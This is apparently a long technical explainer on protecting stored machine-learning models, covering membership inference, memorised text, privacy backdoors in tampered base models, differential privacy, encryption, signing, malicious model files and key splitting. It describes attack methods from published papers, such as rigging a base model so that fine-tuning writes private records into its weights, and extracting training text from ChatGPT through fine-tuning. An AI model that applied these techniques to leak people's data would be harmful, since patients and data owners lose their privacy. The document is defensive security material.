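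LiRA uses only the model's confidence in its answers, so an attacker can run it by querying the model, without access to the weights. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) derived that, under certain assumptions about training, the best possible attack depends on the model only through the loss, so the weights would add nothing. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites a similar argument to support its claim that query attacks are nearly as effective as attacks that use the weights.

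An older paper, *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr et al., 2018), found evidence to the contrary, using an attack that requires the weights. For each record, the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Gradients tend to look different for records that the model was trained on. A second neural network takes the gradients, the loss and the outputs of the model's layers, and learns to distinguish training records from others. In tests on images, shopping histories and hospital discharge records, the gradients revealed significantly more than the outputs did. Adding the outputs of inner layers to those of the last layer barely improved the attack.

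*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) explains why the 2019 theory doesn't settle whether weights reveal more than loss. The theory describes training in which the steps become vanishingly small, whereas ordinary training takes a limited number of fairly large steps. The paper's attack uses the weights to estimate how much a single record influenced the model. On shopping records, it identified 7.5 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for LiRA. The gap was much smaller on clothing images, at 0.9 against 0.6 per cent, and LiRA did slightly better on handwritten digits.

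These models were tiny, with at most 32 hidden units, and the attacker had to know every other record in the training set. The attack was much weaker without that knowledge. Clinic A knows these records and could use the attack to audit its own model, but clinic B doesn't know them.

Keeping the weights in the vault still has practical advantages, because someone with a copy can test any number of scans, see every score at full precision and leave no entry in the vault's log. They can also compare the copy with other models or train it further, which several of the strongest attacks depend on.

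### Language models and fine-tuning

Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, which makes each text harder to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, to test how well LiRA works. When each model saw its training data once, in the amount usually recommended for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

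Repeated training on the same data made the attack stronger. The attack's AUC was 0.744 on a model trained twice on half of the data, compared with 0.620 on one trained once on all of it. On another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. A clinic with a few thousand scans normally trains its classifier on them many times, so the classifier is closer in this respect to the ten-pass model.

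Reported figures for commercial models are much higher. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, used only the text that GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku wrote. They report an average true-positive rate of 42 per cent at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. This is hard to check because the developers of such models don't publish their full training data. Hayes and colleagues also warn that many earlier studies used a model's cut-off date to sort texts into members and non-members. An attack can do well on such a test by recognising newer writing. A false-positive rate of 5 per cent would also be useless to clinic B in the earlier example, because the clinic would wrongly accuse 495 patients.

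Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller and often private dataset, makes membership much easier to detect. The attacker can usually obtain the original (base) model and compare it with the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model predicts a text much better than the base model does, the text may have been in the fine-tuning dataset.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, improved this comparison. The usual method averages the difference in loss over all tokens (words or pieces of words), but a few specialist terms dominate the average because fine-tuning improves the prediction of those terms in every text on the subject. Chen and colleagues instead slide short windows along the text and count each window as one vote for or against membership. Across eleven datasets, the true-positive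 rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent averaged 14.6 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the best earlier attack. The attacker needs the loss for each token, which anyone with the weights can compute and some model servers return on request.

Weights can reveal information about the training data even when developers train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. LoRA is the most common type of adapter. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for the language model Llama 2 on 8,000 medical exam questions. After three passes through the data, the best attack had an AUC of 0.689 when it didn't use the base model and 0.775 when it did. After ten passes, the best attacks came close to 1.0, though the model had also become worse at its task. Anyone who requests an adapter from a vault needs the base model to run it,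 so they always have what the stronger attack requires.

### Properties of the training set

Property inference reveals facts about the training data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on logs from machines handling bitcoin, which can reveal whether those machines were patched against two well-known processor flaws. Clinic A's classifier might similarly reveal which scanner the clinic uses, or that most of its patients come from one ethnic group. This could embarrass the clinic or help a competitor without identifying any patient.

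Model inversion recovers the general features of a class. An attacker could, for instance, search for an image that the classifier would confidently assign to one diagnosis. For a common disease, the result would resemble a blend of many patients, and the attacker would learn little from it that isn't in a textbook. The danger is greater when a class contains only one person, as in face recognition, because a typical image of the class is then a picture of that person.

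### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce some of their training data word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this test every ten characters through the book.

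The probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of all 50 is only about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. As a check, they tested models on books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

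Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 50 per cent covered 43 per cent of the book, and those with a probability of at least 1 per cent covered 91 per cent. The model wrote out nearly the whole book when given only its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent covered only 0.38 per cent of the text.

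A random sample would have missed this, since only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the whole book collection were memorised. Clinic A could likewise find hardly any memorisation on average and overlook one patient whose notes the model has memorised. The comparison is limited because copies and quotations of famous books appear all over the internet, whereas most patients' notes do not. The patients most at risk are probably those whose notes repeat the same passages many times, copied from one visit to the next.

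A successful membership inference attack doesn't mean that the attacker can extract the text. Suri and colleagues describe membership inference as mostly a stand-in for more serious leaks, but Hayes and colleagues found little connection between it and extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. The easiest of these to extract would still have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A model that passes a test for memorised text can therefore still reveal who was in its training data.

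A model that refuses to recite its training data can still reveal it. Chatbots usually don't repeat training data when researchers use the standard extraction methods, but *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from its earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data. OpenAI can restrict what customers do through its interface, but clinic A has no such control over a copy of its model at clinic B.

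### Comparing successive versions

A vault is likely to hold several versions of the same model. If clinic A retrains its classifier every month, B can compare March's weights with April's. Both versions reflect the older patients, so the difference between them gives B evidence about the patients A added in April. Nasr and colleagues describe this case and designed their attack to use several versions of a model at once, because separate attacks on each version would miss some information.

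Experiments on fine-tuned language models show how much comparing two versions of a model, the base and its fine-tuned successor, can help an attacker. Monthly updates to a medical scan classifier may leak more or less than fine-tuning does, depending mainly on how many patients each update adds and how often training repeats their scans.

Deleting a patient's data creates a similar problem. If a patient withdraws consent and A retrains without their scans, anyone with both versions of the model can compare them to try to work out whose scans were removed. Removing the old version from the vault doesn't help if B has already downloaded it. A can reduce the risk by publishing updates less often, so that each one combines changes from many patients, and by giving each requester only the version it needs.

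### Tampered base models

Clinic B's patients are also at risk if B fine-tunes a model that A has tampered with. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how an attacker can alter a model so that fine-tuning writes individual training records into its weights.

The attacker prepares a unit in the network that computes h = max(0, w·x + b), where x is a scan written as a list of numbers. They choose the weights w and b so that the unit outputs zero for almost every scan. When a scan does activate the unit, training changes w by cx and b by c, for some number c. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives the scan x.

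Normally, later scans would activate the unit again and blur the stored scan. To prevent this, the attacker connects the unit to a very large weight, so that the scan that activates it very likely gets a wrong diagnosis. The resulting training update is so large that the unit never activates again, and the scan stays in the weights until training ends. To recover it, the attacker needs only the fine-tuned model and the original values of w and b. The trap fails if the classifier gives the right diagnosis by chance, which would happen about one time in ten with ten possible diagnoses.

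Feng and Tramèr built such traps into two widely used models, one for images and one for text. After fine-tuning, they recovered dozens of records in all, as recognisable greyscale images and nearly perfect sentences. The tampering reduced accuracy somewhat, although an attacker could compensate by starting from a better model. They assumed that the victim fine-tunes all the weights, and they did not test adapters. In a variant of the attack, someone who could only query the fine-tuned model learned with certainty whether one chosen record was in its training data.

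Two other 2024 papers show attacks that are less damaging but easier to carry out. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with base models so that membership inference by query worked much better after fine-tuning. *PreCurious* (2024) reports greater leakage even when the victim trains only a small adapter or stops training early, both of which normally reduce the risk. According to *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), the *PreCurious* attacker trains the base model in advance so that it quickly overfits to the private data, and also delays the model's progress so that the victim trains for longer.

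Ran and colleagues consider the *PreCurious* scenario demanding because the victim must use the attacker's copy of the base model. But requesters in a model vault routinely do this. B might download A's classifier, fine-tune it on its own patients' data and deposit the improved version, which A could then request. A's signature would be valid throughout, since it proves only who supplied the model. B would be safer starting from a model whose supplier cannot obtain the fine-tuned version.

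### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, D a training set, and D′ the same set without one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that training would have produced much the same range of models without the record. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the first term alone doesn't hold.

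The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would make a particular attacker declare the record a member. The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. If δ is negligible, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can therefore identify at most about 0.74 per cent of members, and a positive result can multiply the odds of membership by at most about 7.39. If B thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a patient was in A's data, a positive result could raise this to about 7 per cent at most. These limits apply to every attacker, even one with the weights, unlimited computing power and all the other training records.

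For ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the same calculation gives a limit of 298 per cent. Because no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the bound is informative only at false-positive rates below about 0.03 per cent.

Developers usually obtain a differential privacy guarantee by training the model with a method called DP-SGD. In each training step, they compute a separate gradient for every record in a batch and shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C. They then add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and use the result to adjust the weights. Shortening the gradients limits how much any record can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. Each step adds to the privacy loss, and developers track the total to get the final ε.

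Some developers accept values of ε above 8 because they expect real attackers to learn far less than the formula allows. Feng and Tramèr show that this is unsafe if someone else supplied the base model. They built a backdoor that concentrates the target record's gradient on a few weights in every step, which is the worst case the formula assumes. An attacker who only queried the finished model then learned nearly as much as the formula allows. If clinic B fine-tunes a model from the vault, it needs a small ε.

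### The cost in accuracy

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). Despite its name, the paper is not about storing models. It compares the model with a recent Google model of the same size and with GPT-2 (2019), both trained without differential privacy. The table gives three of the scores, in per cent.

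| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training method. But a test with about a million training samples found no memorised text in VaultGemma, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

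Differential privacy could well reduce accuracy more for clinic A than it did for Google. Google used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, which spread the noise over enough records to preserve the useful signal. A clinic with a few thousand scans cannot use batches that large. But it could start from a public image model and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, so the model has less to learn from the noisy steps.

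Some defences reduce accuracy less than differential privacy does, but they offer no formal guarantee. Ran and colleagues compared defences for their adapters and found that differential privacy did not protect the data without making the model less useful. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the trainable units in each step, lowered the AUC of the best attack by up to 0.154 while the model stayed about as good. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* similarly found that ordinary measures against overfitting gave good protection without reducing accuracy. But such tests cover only the attacks that the researchers tried, and Carlini and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later defeated many defences of this kind. Clinic A cannot recall a model once it has released the weights, so it has to consider future attacks too. That is a good reason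 to accept some loss of accuracy for a formal guarantee, at least if being in the training set reveals a diagnosis.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee protects one record, but one person may have several. If clinic A trains with ε = 2 per scan, a patient with two scans has an effective ε of 4, and the limit on the true-positive rate rises from 0.74 to about 5.5 per cent. With three scans the limit is about 40 per cent, and with four the patient's ε is 8 and the bound no longer limits the rate. *VaultGemma* has the same limitation. It protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate record. Clinic A should therefore define a record as everything it holds about one patient, although this requires more noise for the same ε.

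Privacy loss also adds up across releases. If A trains four versions on the same patients, each with ε = 2, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 8 for someone who collects all four. More careful accounting can lower the total, but the loss still grows with each release. A vault that offers monthly updates therefore needs a privacy budget for the whole series.

Facts that appear in many people's records have little protection. If forty patients' notes mention an outbreak at the same care home, removing any one patient barely changes what the model learns about it. Property inference succeeds for the same reason, since the make-up of a training set doesn't depend on any single record. The model may also reveal something about people who were never in the data. If it learns that a faint shadow on a scan often means early disease, anyone with the model and a person's scan can infer whether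 that person is likely to have the disease.

Differential privacy also protects only the data used in the training stages that apply it. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning leaves the base model's original training data exposed, so calling the finished model "private" may create a false sense of security. If clinic A fine-tunes a public model with differential privacy, its own patients are protected, but the model can still reveal what the base model memorised about other people.

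## Encrypting, signing and replicating stored models

Clinic A has trained its classifier, with or without differential privacy, and wants to store it on the edge server. To deposit it, the clinic hashes the files, encrypts them, signs the result, wraps the key and uploads everything. The clinic should do every step except the upload on its own computer, because the server's operator can read anything that arrives unencrypted.

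### A deposit step by step

Clinic A first hashes all the model's files, including the configuration and any code that goes with the weights. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, along with the model's version number. Clinic B needs this list to tell a swapped file from the original.

The clinic then generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the files with AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which hides a file's contents and detects changes to it. The AES cipher turns the key, a starting value called the IV and a counter into a stream of random-looking bits. The computer flips each bit of the file where the stream has a 1. It also uses the key to compute a short tag from the encrypted file. Whoever decrypts the file recomputes the tag first and rejects the file if the tags differ.

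Encryption without an authentication tag would keep the weights secret but let the operator tamper with them. Flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file, so an operator who knows the layout could reverse the sign of a chosen weight without knowing the key.

The IV must never repeat under the same key. According to NIST (2023), the American standards institute, the security of GCM strongly depends on this and on the length of the tag. If clinic A encrypted two files with the same key and IV, both would use the same stream of bits, and anyone could cancel it out by combining the encrypted files. If one file was a public base model and the other was A's fine-tuned version, an attacker could then calculate A's weights exactly. Gueron warns in a draft internet standard that a repeated IV can also destroy the protection against tampering. Using a new data key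 for every deposit avoids the problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces that the revised standard will no longer allow tags shorter than 96 bits.

The tag does not prove that the model came from clinic A, because anyone with the data key can compute a valid tag for a different file. Clinic B needs that key to use the model, so B could forge a model or help the operator forge one. Clinic A therefore signs the manifest with its private key, which it shares with nobody.

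The next step is key wrapping, which means encrypting the data key under a second key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends storing the wrapped data key near the data and keeping the wrapping key in a central service. Clinic A could also wrap the data key with B's public key. To admit a third clinic, A wraps the same 32-byte key again and leaves the 58 MB file unchanged. Without wrapping, A would have to leave the data key unprotected or encrypt the whole model separately for each requester.

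Replacing a wrapping key takes equally little work, but anyone who has already unwrapped the data key can still use it to decrypt the model. To prevent this, clinic A has to encrypt the model again with a new data key, though anyone who kept the old data key and the old encrypted file can still open that file.

Finally, A uploads the encrypted files, the manifest, the signature and the wrapped keys. The protection now depends on the software that loads the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes that this software refuse to start a model whenever the check fails, including when the signature is missing. An attacker who controls the storage can delete a signature, so software that accepts unsigned models offers no protection. The drawback is that the same attacker can stop the model from starting.

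Checking the hash of a large model can add very little to its delivery time. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB file on a cloud server during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time. Hashing it afterwards added 53 per cent, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again.

### Encrypting each tensor separately

The simplest way to encrypt a model is to encrypt the whole file in one piece. The computer then has to read and decrypt all of it before using any part, because it cannot check the authentication tag until it has read the whole file. This takes a fraction of a second for clinic A's classifier but is inconveniently slow for a language model a thousand times larger. AES-GCM also cannot encrypt more than about 69 GB in one piece, because its counter runs out.

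*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the safetensors format so that software can decrypt only the parts it needs. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own data key and leaves it in its usual place in the file. The header stays readable and gains the IV, the tag and the wrapped data key of each tensor, about 0.25 KB in all. One master key unwraps all the data keys.

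The header also contains a signature, directions for finding the keys, and an access policy. When someone opens the file, the software checks the signature and the part of the policy that concerns the local machine, then requests the master key. If a remote service holds that key, the service checks the rest of the policy before releasing it. The software then decrypts each tensor when a program first uses it and keeps the result in memory. A hostile operator can alter the software to skip the local policy check, so only the remote one restrains them.

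CryptoTensors has two gaps that matter in a vault. First, the software uses the header to find the key for checking the signature, so an operator who replaces the header could point the software to their own key. Clinic B's software should accept only public keys that B already trusts. Second, the signature covers the tensors' tags but no hashes of their contents, and someone who has a tensor's data key can construct a different tensor with the same tag. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker without keys, but in a vault every authorised requester has them. Adding a hash of each tensor to the signed header would close this second gap.

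Zhu and colleagues measured how long two common programs for running language models, Transformers and vLLM, took to load Qwen3 models. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Model | Transformers, unencrypted | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, unencrypted | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

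The paper reports that models loaded about eight times slower on average in vLLM, but its figures for six models average about 13 times. Once loaded, the models ran at practically the same speed as before. Decryption accounts for little of the delay. Loading one tensor of about 300 MB took 0.41 seconds, including 0.06 seconds for decryption. Nearly all the rest was spent copying data within memory, which better software could reduce. The copying also roughly tripled peak memory use in one test. The test machine had 512 GB of memory, and an edge server with much less might not be able to load the largest models this way.

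The format also allows an owner to encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting a random tenth of them added about 5 per cent to the time to save an 8-billion-weight model. Partial encryption suits a model that consists of a public base and a few private layers. If clinic A's fine-tuning changed every layer, any layer it left unencrypted would reveal part of what the model learned.

For a 58 MB classifier, encrypting the whole file is the better choice. Loading only parts of it would save almost no time, and a readable header would reveal the names and dimensions of the layers.

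### Files that run code when opened

Encryption prevents the operator from scanning a deposit for malicious code, so clinic B has to protect itself when it opens the file. The danger is greatest with pickle, because a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These instructions can import a Python module and call functions that execute any code they receive, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains.

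Some newer formats describe the model as data but still let the file specify which functions to call. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined Keras, a popular machine-learning library whose "safe mode" is meant to block harmful files. They wrote a model description that listed Python's function for running system commands as if it were a layer of the network, and Keras ran their command while loading the model. For files in an older format, Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning.

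The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities across Keras and Skops, a format for simpler models. Each let a file run arbitrary code. The scanners on Hugging Face's model-sharing site did not reliably catch such files. The developers have since fixed the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for this level of protection.

Safetensors removes this risk because its files can't name a function. Hugging Face also limits the header to 100 MB so that a malformed file can't fill the computer's memory. But a file of weights is useless without a program that builds the network, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that safetensors only moves the problem of trust to that program. If clinic A used a published architecture, B can take the program from a standard library. Otherwise A has to supply the code, and B should read it before running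 it.

### What a signature covers

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has standardised the kind of manifest and signature used in clinic A's deposit as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the model, with one signature over the whole list. The model stays unchanged. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or Sigstore, a public service that ties a signature to the signer's login identity, so they don't have to look after a long-lived key. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

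A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes a model's templates, which are the fixed text and code that prepare a user's input. Many publishers sign only the weights, so the signature stays valid after the change. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the software checks all of it before running the model.

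A signature is also little help if people run a different file from the one the owner signed. Many users of open language models run quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits and are often made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies. None recorded enough about how the copies were made for an outsider to repeat the process and compare the results bit for bit. When Liu and Tsai supplied two kinds of missing settings for four of the collections, they could reproduce seven of eight files exactly. This suggests that better records would solve much of the problem.

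Whoever makes a quantized copy can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the developer's weights. Clinic A can avoid this problem by making any smaller version itself and signing that too. The operator couldn't make one anyway without reading the model.

A model with a complete and valid signature can still contain a backdoor, so clinic B has to test the model before relying on it.

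### Old versions with valid signatures

Signatures on old versions stay valid, and an operator can exploit this. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the documentation for a design for safe software updates, describes several such attacks. In a rollback attack, the operator gives clinic B an older version than the one it already has. In a freeze attack, the operator keeps offering B the same version and hides newer ones. A mix-and-match attack combines files from different releases, such as the weights from March with the configuration from April.

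A manifest that covers all the files of a release prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. To prevent rollback, clinic A puts the version number in the signed manifest, and B's software stores the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. This does not protect a new requester, which has no earlier number to compare, and it does not reveal a freeze.

For both cases, A can regularly sign a short statement such as "version 7 is current until Friday". If B can't obtain a valid statement after Friday, something is wrong, although the cause may be a broken connection rather than an attack. B then has to decide whether to keep using version 7. For a diagnostic model with no known fault, using it for a few more days is probably safer than switching it off.

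The private signing key is another weak point, because anyone who steals it can sign a malicious version 8. The Update Framework recommends having a quick way to replace keys and requiring signatures from several of them, so that stealing one is not enough. Clinic A could keep one key with its technical staff and another with its radiologists.

### Where to keep the master key

A wrapped data key is only as safe as the master key that wraps it. The table compares four places to keep the master key, assuming that the edge server decrypts and runs the model on ordinary hardware.

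| Place | If a thief takes the disk | If a thief takes the server | If the operator is hostile | Can the model start offline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same disk | Model exposed | Model exposed | Model exposed | Yes |
| TPM | Model safe | Model at risk | Model exposed | Yes |
| Hardware security module elsewhere on the site | Model safe | Model safe if the module stays behind | Model exposed, master key safe | Yes |
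| Central service | Model safe | Model safe once the owner blocks the server | Model exposed, master key safe | No |

A TPM is a small security chip in the server. It can store the key that decrypts the disk and release it only if the machine has started with the expected software, so the disk can't be read in another computer. But a thief who takes the whole server also takes the chip, and can start the machine as usual unless it requires a password. An unstaffed site usually has nobody to enter one, and its server needs to restart by itself after a power cut.

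A hardware security module, a stronger and more expensive device, keeps the master key inside and unwraps data keys on request. An intruder on the server can't copy the master key but can have the module unwrap a data key, just as the legitimate software does. The data key then appears in the server's memory, where the operator can read it.

In Huawei's AI-VAULT, a central service keeps the master key away from the site. The service creates the key and exports it to a separate tool that encrypts the model. The edge device receives the encrypted file and a different, pre-shared key, which its software uses to identify itself to the service. Decryption goes through the central service, and the decrypted model appears only in a file system in the device's memory. Huawei states that someone who steals the device can't obtain the master key or run the model. This must assume that the stolen device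 can no longer reach the service, since it may still have the key that identifies it. Clinic A would have to notice the theft and cancel that key.

Keeping the key in a remote service makes the server dependent on a network connection. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* describes a common set-up in which every encryption or decryption requires a request to the service. A model already in memory keeps running through a network outage. But if a storm cut both power and network at a rural clinic, the server would lose its classifier from memory and could not decrypt it again until the network returned, even with a generator. The server could keep a copy of the key for such outages, but to survive a restart the copy would have to be stored on the server, where a thief could take it. Storing that copy in a TPM is a reasonable compromise if the building is secure.

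To protect the running model from the operator as well, the owner has to withhold the key until the server proves that it will run the model in protected hardware.

### Copies on many servers

Clinic A may want to store its model on several servers so that requesters can still use it if one fails. But each readable copy adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each server has a 2 per cent chance of being breached in a year, independently of the others. With ten servers, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

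The owner may also not know about every copy. Kliukovkin found that a server that had run a 140 GB model before could start it again in 11.7 seconds from a cached copy, but took about 41 minutes with a new download. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep copies, which stay in the cache after the program stops.

Clinic A can put the encrypted model on as many servers as it likes without each copy adding to the risk of exposure, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. However, the key service then becomes the single point of failure. If A copies the key to every server to avoid this, a breach of any one server exposes the model.

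### Splitting the key

Secret sharing divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard scheme in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, whereas infinitely many parabolas pass through any two.

To split a key s among five servers so that any three can rebuild it, clinic A picks two random numbers a and b and computes

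f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod p),

where p is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Server 1 receives f(1), server 2 receives f(2), and so on. The key is f(0), which no server receives.

With p = 17, s = 6, a = 1 and b = 3, the five shares are 10, 3, 2, 7 and 1. Servers 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key from the formula s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) (mod 17), which gives 30 − 9 + 2 = 23, or 6 after reducing modulo 17. Servers 1 and 2 alone can compute only that s = 21 + f(3) (mod 17). Each of the 17 possible values of f(3) would give a different key, so their two shares reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power they have.

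The number of shares required determines the balance between secrecy and availability. The table is based on the same 2 per cent chance of a breach as before, with each of the five servers working 95 per cent of the time.

| Shares needed | Chance that attackers obtain the key | Chance that enough servers are working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 99.99997% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 99.997% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 99.9% |
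| 4 | 0.00008% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 77.4% |

With three shares needed, the key is much safer than on a single server and also more available. The chance of a leak is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five breaches:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that breaches are independent. Five edge servers probably run the same operating system and the same vault software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it on all five. Even a one in a thousand chance of such a flaw in a given year raises the chance of a leak almost 14-fold, from 0.008 to about 0.11 per cent. Failures are also linked, for instance when a faulty update stops every server at once.

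Splitting the key also does not protect against an operator who runs three of the five servers. Clinic A should place the shares with different organisations that use different software and administrators. This costs more to set up and maintain, but adding servers run by the same company would hardly reduce the risk.

The machine that combines the shares also ends up holding the whole key. No operator sees the key if clinic B collects the shares and decrypts the model on its own computer, but if an edge server does this, its operator can copy the key. A dishonest server might also send a false share, which would produce a wrong key. The AES-GCM tag check would then fail, and B could try other sets of three shares until one worked.

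Attackers might collect one share this year and another the next. Clinic A can guard against this by periodically choosing new random numbers a and b for the same key and replacing all the shares. Old shares cannot be combined with new ones to recover the key, so this protects the key as long as the servers delete the old shares.

### Content-addressed storage

When a model is stored on many servers, clinic B has to find a copy and check that it is the right one. Content-addressed storage solves both problems by using a file's hash as its address. B requests the file by its hash, accepts it from any machine that has it, and checks that the hash of what it receives matches. IPFS, a public network of computers that pass files to one another, works this way.

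B still needs a trustworthy source for the hash, such as a manifest signed by clinic A. Every new version has a different address, so B also cannot learn from the network which version is current, and A has to publish the same dated statements as before. The network doesn't guarantee that a file remains available either. Computers on IPFS typically keep files their owners chose to store or recently fetched, so clinic A must run or pay for machines that keep its model.

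Deletion is even harder. Clinic A can delete its own copies of the file and ask others to delete theirs, but it can't force them to or find out whether they have. This is a serious drawback if a patient withdraws consent and the clinic has promised to remove every model trained on their scans.

The usual substitute is to destroy the key. If a central service holds the only wrapping key, the owner can have the service destroy it, an option Google mentions for its own service. The encrypted copies are then useless to anyone who never had the data key. But if clinic A wrapped the data key with clinic B's public key and published the wrapped key beside the model, only B can destroy the private key that opens it. Anyone who saved both files can wait for B's private key to leak, or for a quantum computer able to break the public-key encryption. Clinic A should therefore put a model on a public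 network only if it can accept that the encrypted file may exist forever.

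## Deciding who may obtain a model

Clinic A wants to give the data key for its encrypted classifier to clinic B, and perhaps to other hospitals that have not asked for it yet. Access-control methods differ in who decides which recipients get the key, what carries out those decisions, and how much clinic A has to trust the operator.

### Rules that a server enforces

An access list names the parties that may obtain the model, and the server refuses everyone else. Listing roles instead of individuals keeps the list short. For example, clinic A can admit "radiologists at clinic B" and let B decide which of its staff have that role. *State-of-the-Art and Guidelines for Model Stores* (Bayar, Samanlı and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate permissions for viewing, downloading and modifying a model, as well as a record of who accesses it.

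Lists and roles only work if clinic A knows its requesters in advance. With an attribute rule, it can describe them instead, for example as cardiology departments at hospitals that belong to a certain association. Clinic B must then prove that it fits the description, perhaps with a certificate signed by the association. One program on the server decides whether the request meets the rule, and another releases or withholds the file. ETSI's *STF529*, a project page of the European telecommunications standards body, warns that attackers may compromise these programs, especially the one that enforces the decision.

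A capability is a digital ticket signed by clinic A that lets its holder, for example, download version 7 until Friday. The server checks the signature and the date and does not need to know who the holder is. B can pass the ticket to a colleague, but a thief can use it too, so A should give the ticket a short lifetime or tie it to B's own key. A data key works in much the same way but never expires.

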